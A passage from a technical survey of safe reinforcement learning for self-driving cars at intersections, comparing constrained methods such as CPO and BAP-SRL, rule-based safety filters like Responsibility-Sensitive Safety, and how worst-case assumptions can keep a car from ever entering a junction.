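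A constrained algorithm may still exceed its limit. Agents trained with CPO crashed in 25.9% of episodes here, more than with any other method, and almost never froze. CPO had also exceeded the limit by a wide margin in Safety Gym.

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder situation at a CARLA intersection with traffic lights. A cyclist ran a red light while one vehicle followed the learner 1 metre behind and another drove alongside. Stopping could therefore cause a collision, unlike in a simulator with no traffic behind the learner. The paper set separate limits on collisions with each of the three and on the predicted risk from each.

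Limits on different risks can conflict. Braking for a cyclist increases the danger from behind, so the two limits change the policy in opposite directions. Lian and colleagues measured this conflict during training with ordinary PPO and Lagrangian limits, and they warn that it can paralyse the policy. Their method gives each limit more weight when the agent has had difficulty meeting it or when the current predicted risk is high.

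In 100 test episodes, ordinary PPO crashed in 44%, PPO with Lagrangian limits in 23%, and the new method in 9%. The new method averaged 13.3 km/h, slightly slower than ordinary PPO at 14.2 km/h but faster than PPO with Lagrangian limits at 11.2 km/h.

Even so, 9% is far above the limit. A collision added 50 to the cost, and the limit for each of the three road users was 0.1, which allows about one collision in 500 episodes if we ignore discounting. Training lasted 4 million steps with one multiplier update every 200,000, and these 20 updates may have been too few for the multipliers to take full effect.

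The results include no completion rate, and the time to reach the goal covers only successful episodes. The spread of average speeds gives a partial check on how many cars never moved. For the new method, the standard deviation between episodes was 1.5 km/h, so at most about 1% of the cars could have stood still throughout. For CPO it was 4.2 km/h, which allows up to about 13%. A car that drove up to the junction and then stopped would have an average speed above zero, so this check can't count refusals.

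### Safety filters

A safety filter checks the agent's chosen actions and replaces any that break a safety rule. Leng and colleagues' action correction is a filter that relies on a learned estimate of danger. Other filters use fixed rules, so that safety doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the driving system into a learned part and a planner that does not learn. The learned part chooses a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner then works out the car's path for the next second. The path must stay on the road and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. Because the planner rules out dangerous paths, the learned part can be trained without an enormous crash penalty.

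The learned part can still choose to give way to everyone, so its reward has to make completing the manoeuvre worthwhile. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied the system to a simulated road where cars from both sides had to merge across one another. They describe the test as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment and give no collision or completion rates.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of rules for such filters. Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the rules would prevent all accidents if every car followed them, and they are meant to allow assertive but not aggressive driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that a formal version of the rules prevents collisions in the direction of travel, but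 the proof doesn't cover traffic crossing at a junction.

RSS sets its safe distances by assuming the worst behaviour within stated limits on acceleration and braking. At a junction, these limits can determine whether a car ever enters. Suppose a car needs four seconds to cross the path of traffic approaching at 10 m/s. If the filter assumes the traffic keeps a constant speed, the next vehicle must be at least 40 metres away, or four seconds. If the filter allows for acceleration of 3 m/s², that vehicle could cover another 24 metres in the same time, so the gap must be at least 64 metres, or 6.4 seconds at 10 m/s.

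In the earlier example with an average gap of 2 seconds, a 4-second gap appears within 13 seconds in about 61% of episodes, and a 6.4-second gap in about 24%. With an assumed acceleration of 1 m/s², a long enough gap appears in about 46%. In the remaining episodes, the filter would keep the car out of the junction even with a collision penalty of zero. This simplified calculation does not fully implement RSS, but it shows how worst-case assumptions can cause refusal without any failure of learning.

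No published experiment appears to measure how often an RSS filter keeps a learned driver out of a junction. Abouelazm and colleagues trained a CARLA driver with a risk penalty adapted from RSS, and it never timed out in the reported results. That finding may not apply to a filter, because a driver can accept a penalty if the reward for progress is large enough, but it can't override a filter.

A filter based on probabilities can restrict an agent less than one based on the worst case. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, the agent limited to actions that were almost certainly safe still completed its turns quickly. That result depends on an accurate model of how other road users behave.

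*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) combines a planner that repeatedly calculates the best short-term path with a learned component that supplies a suggested speed. At an intersection, the combination had a 6.5% higher success rate and a 21.2% lower collision rate than the planner alone, both in relative terms. Compared with PPO alone, success was 16.2% higher and collisions were 26.3% lower. Only PPO had a substantial share of episodes that ended in neither success nor collision. Adding a planner therefore did not make this car more likely to get stuck, although the experiment did not test RSS.

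A filter also changes what the agent learns. It prevents the early crashes that teach an agent to stay out of the junction, but if it blocks nearly every entry, the agent gets hardly any practice at crossing. A tester can find the cause of a refusal by recording both the agent's choice and the action the car carried out. If the agent chose to go and the filter stopped it, changing the collision penalty won't get the car through the junction.
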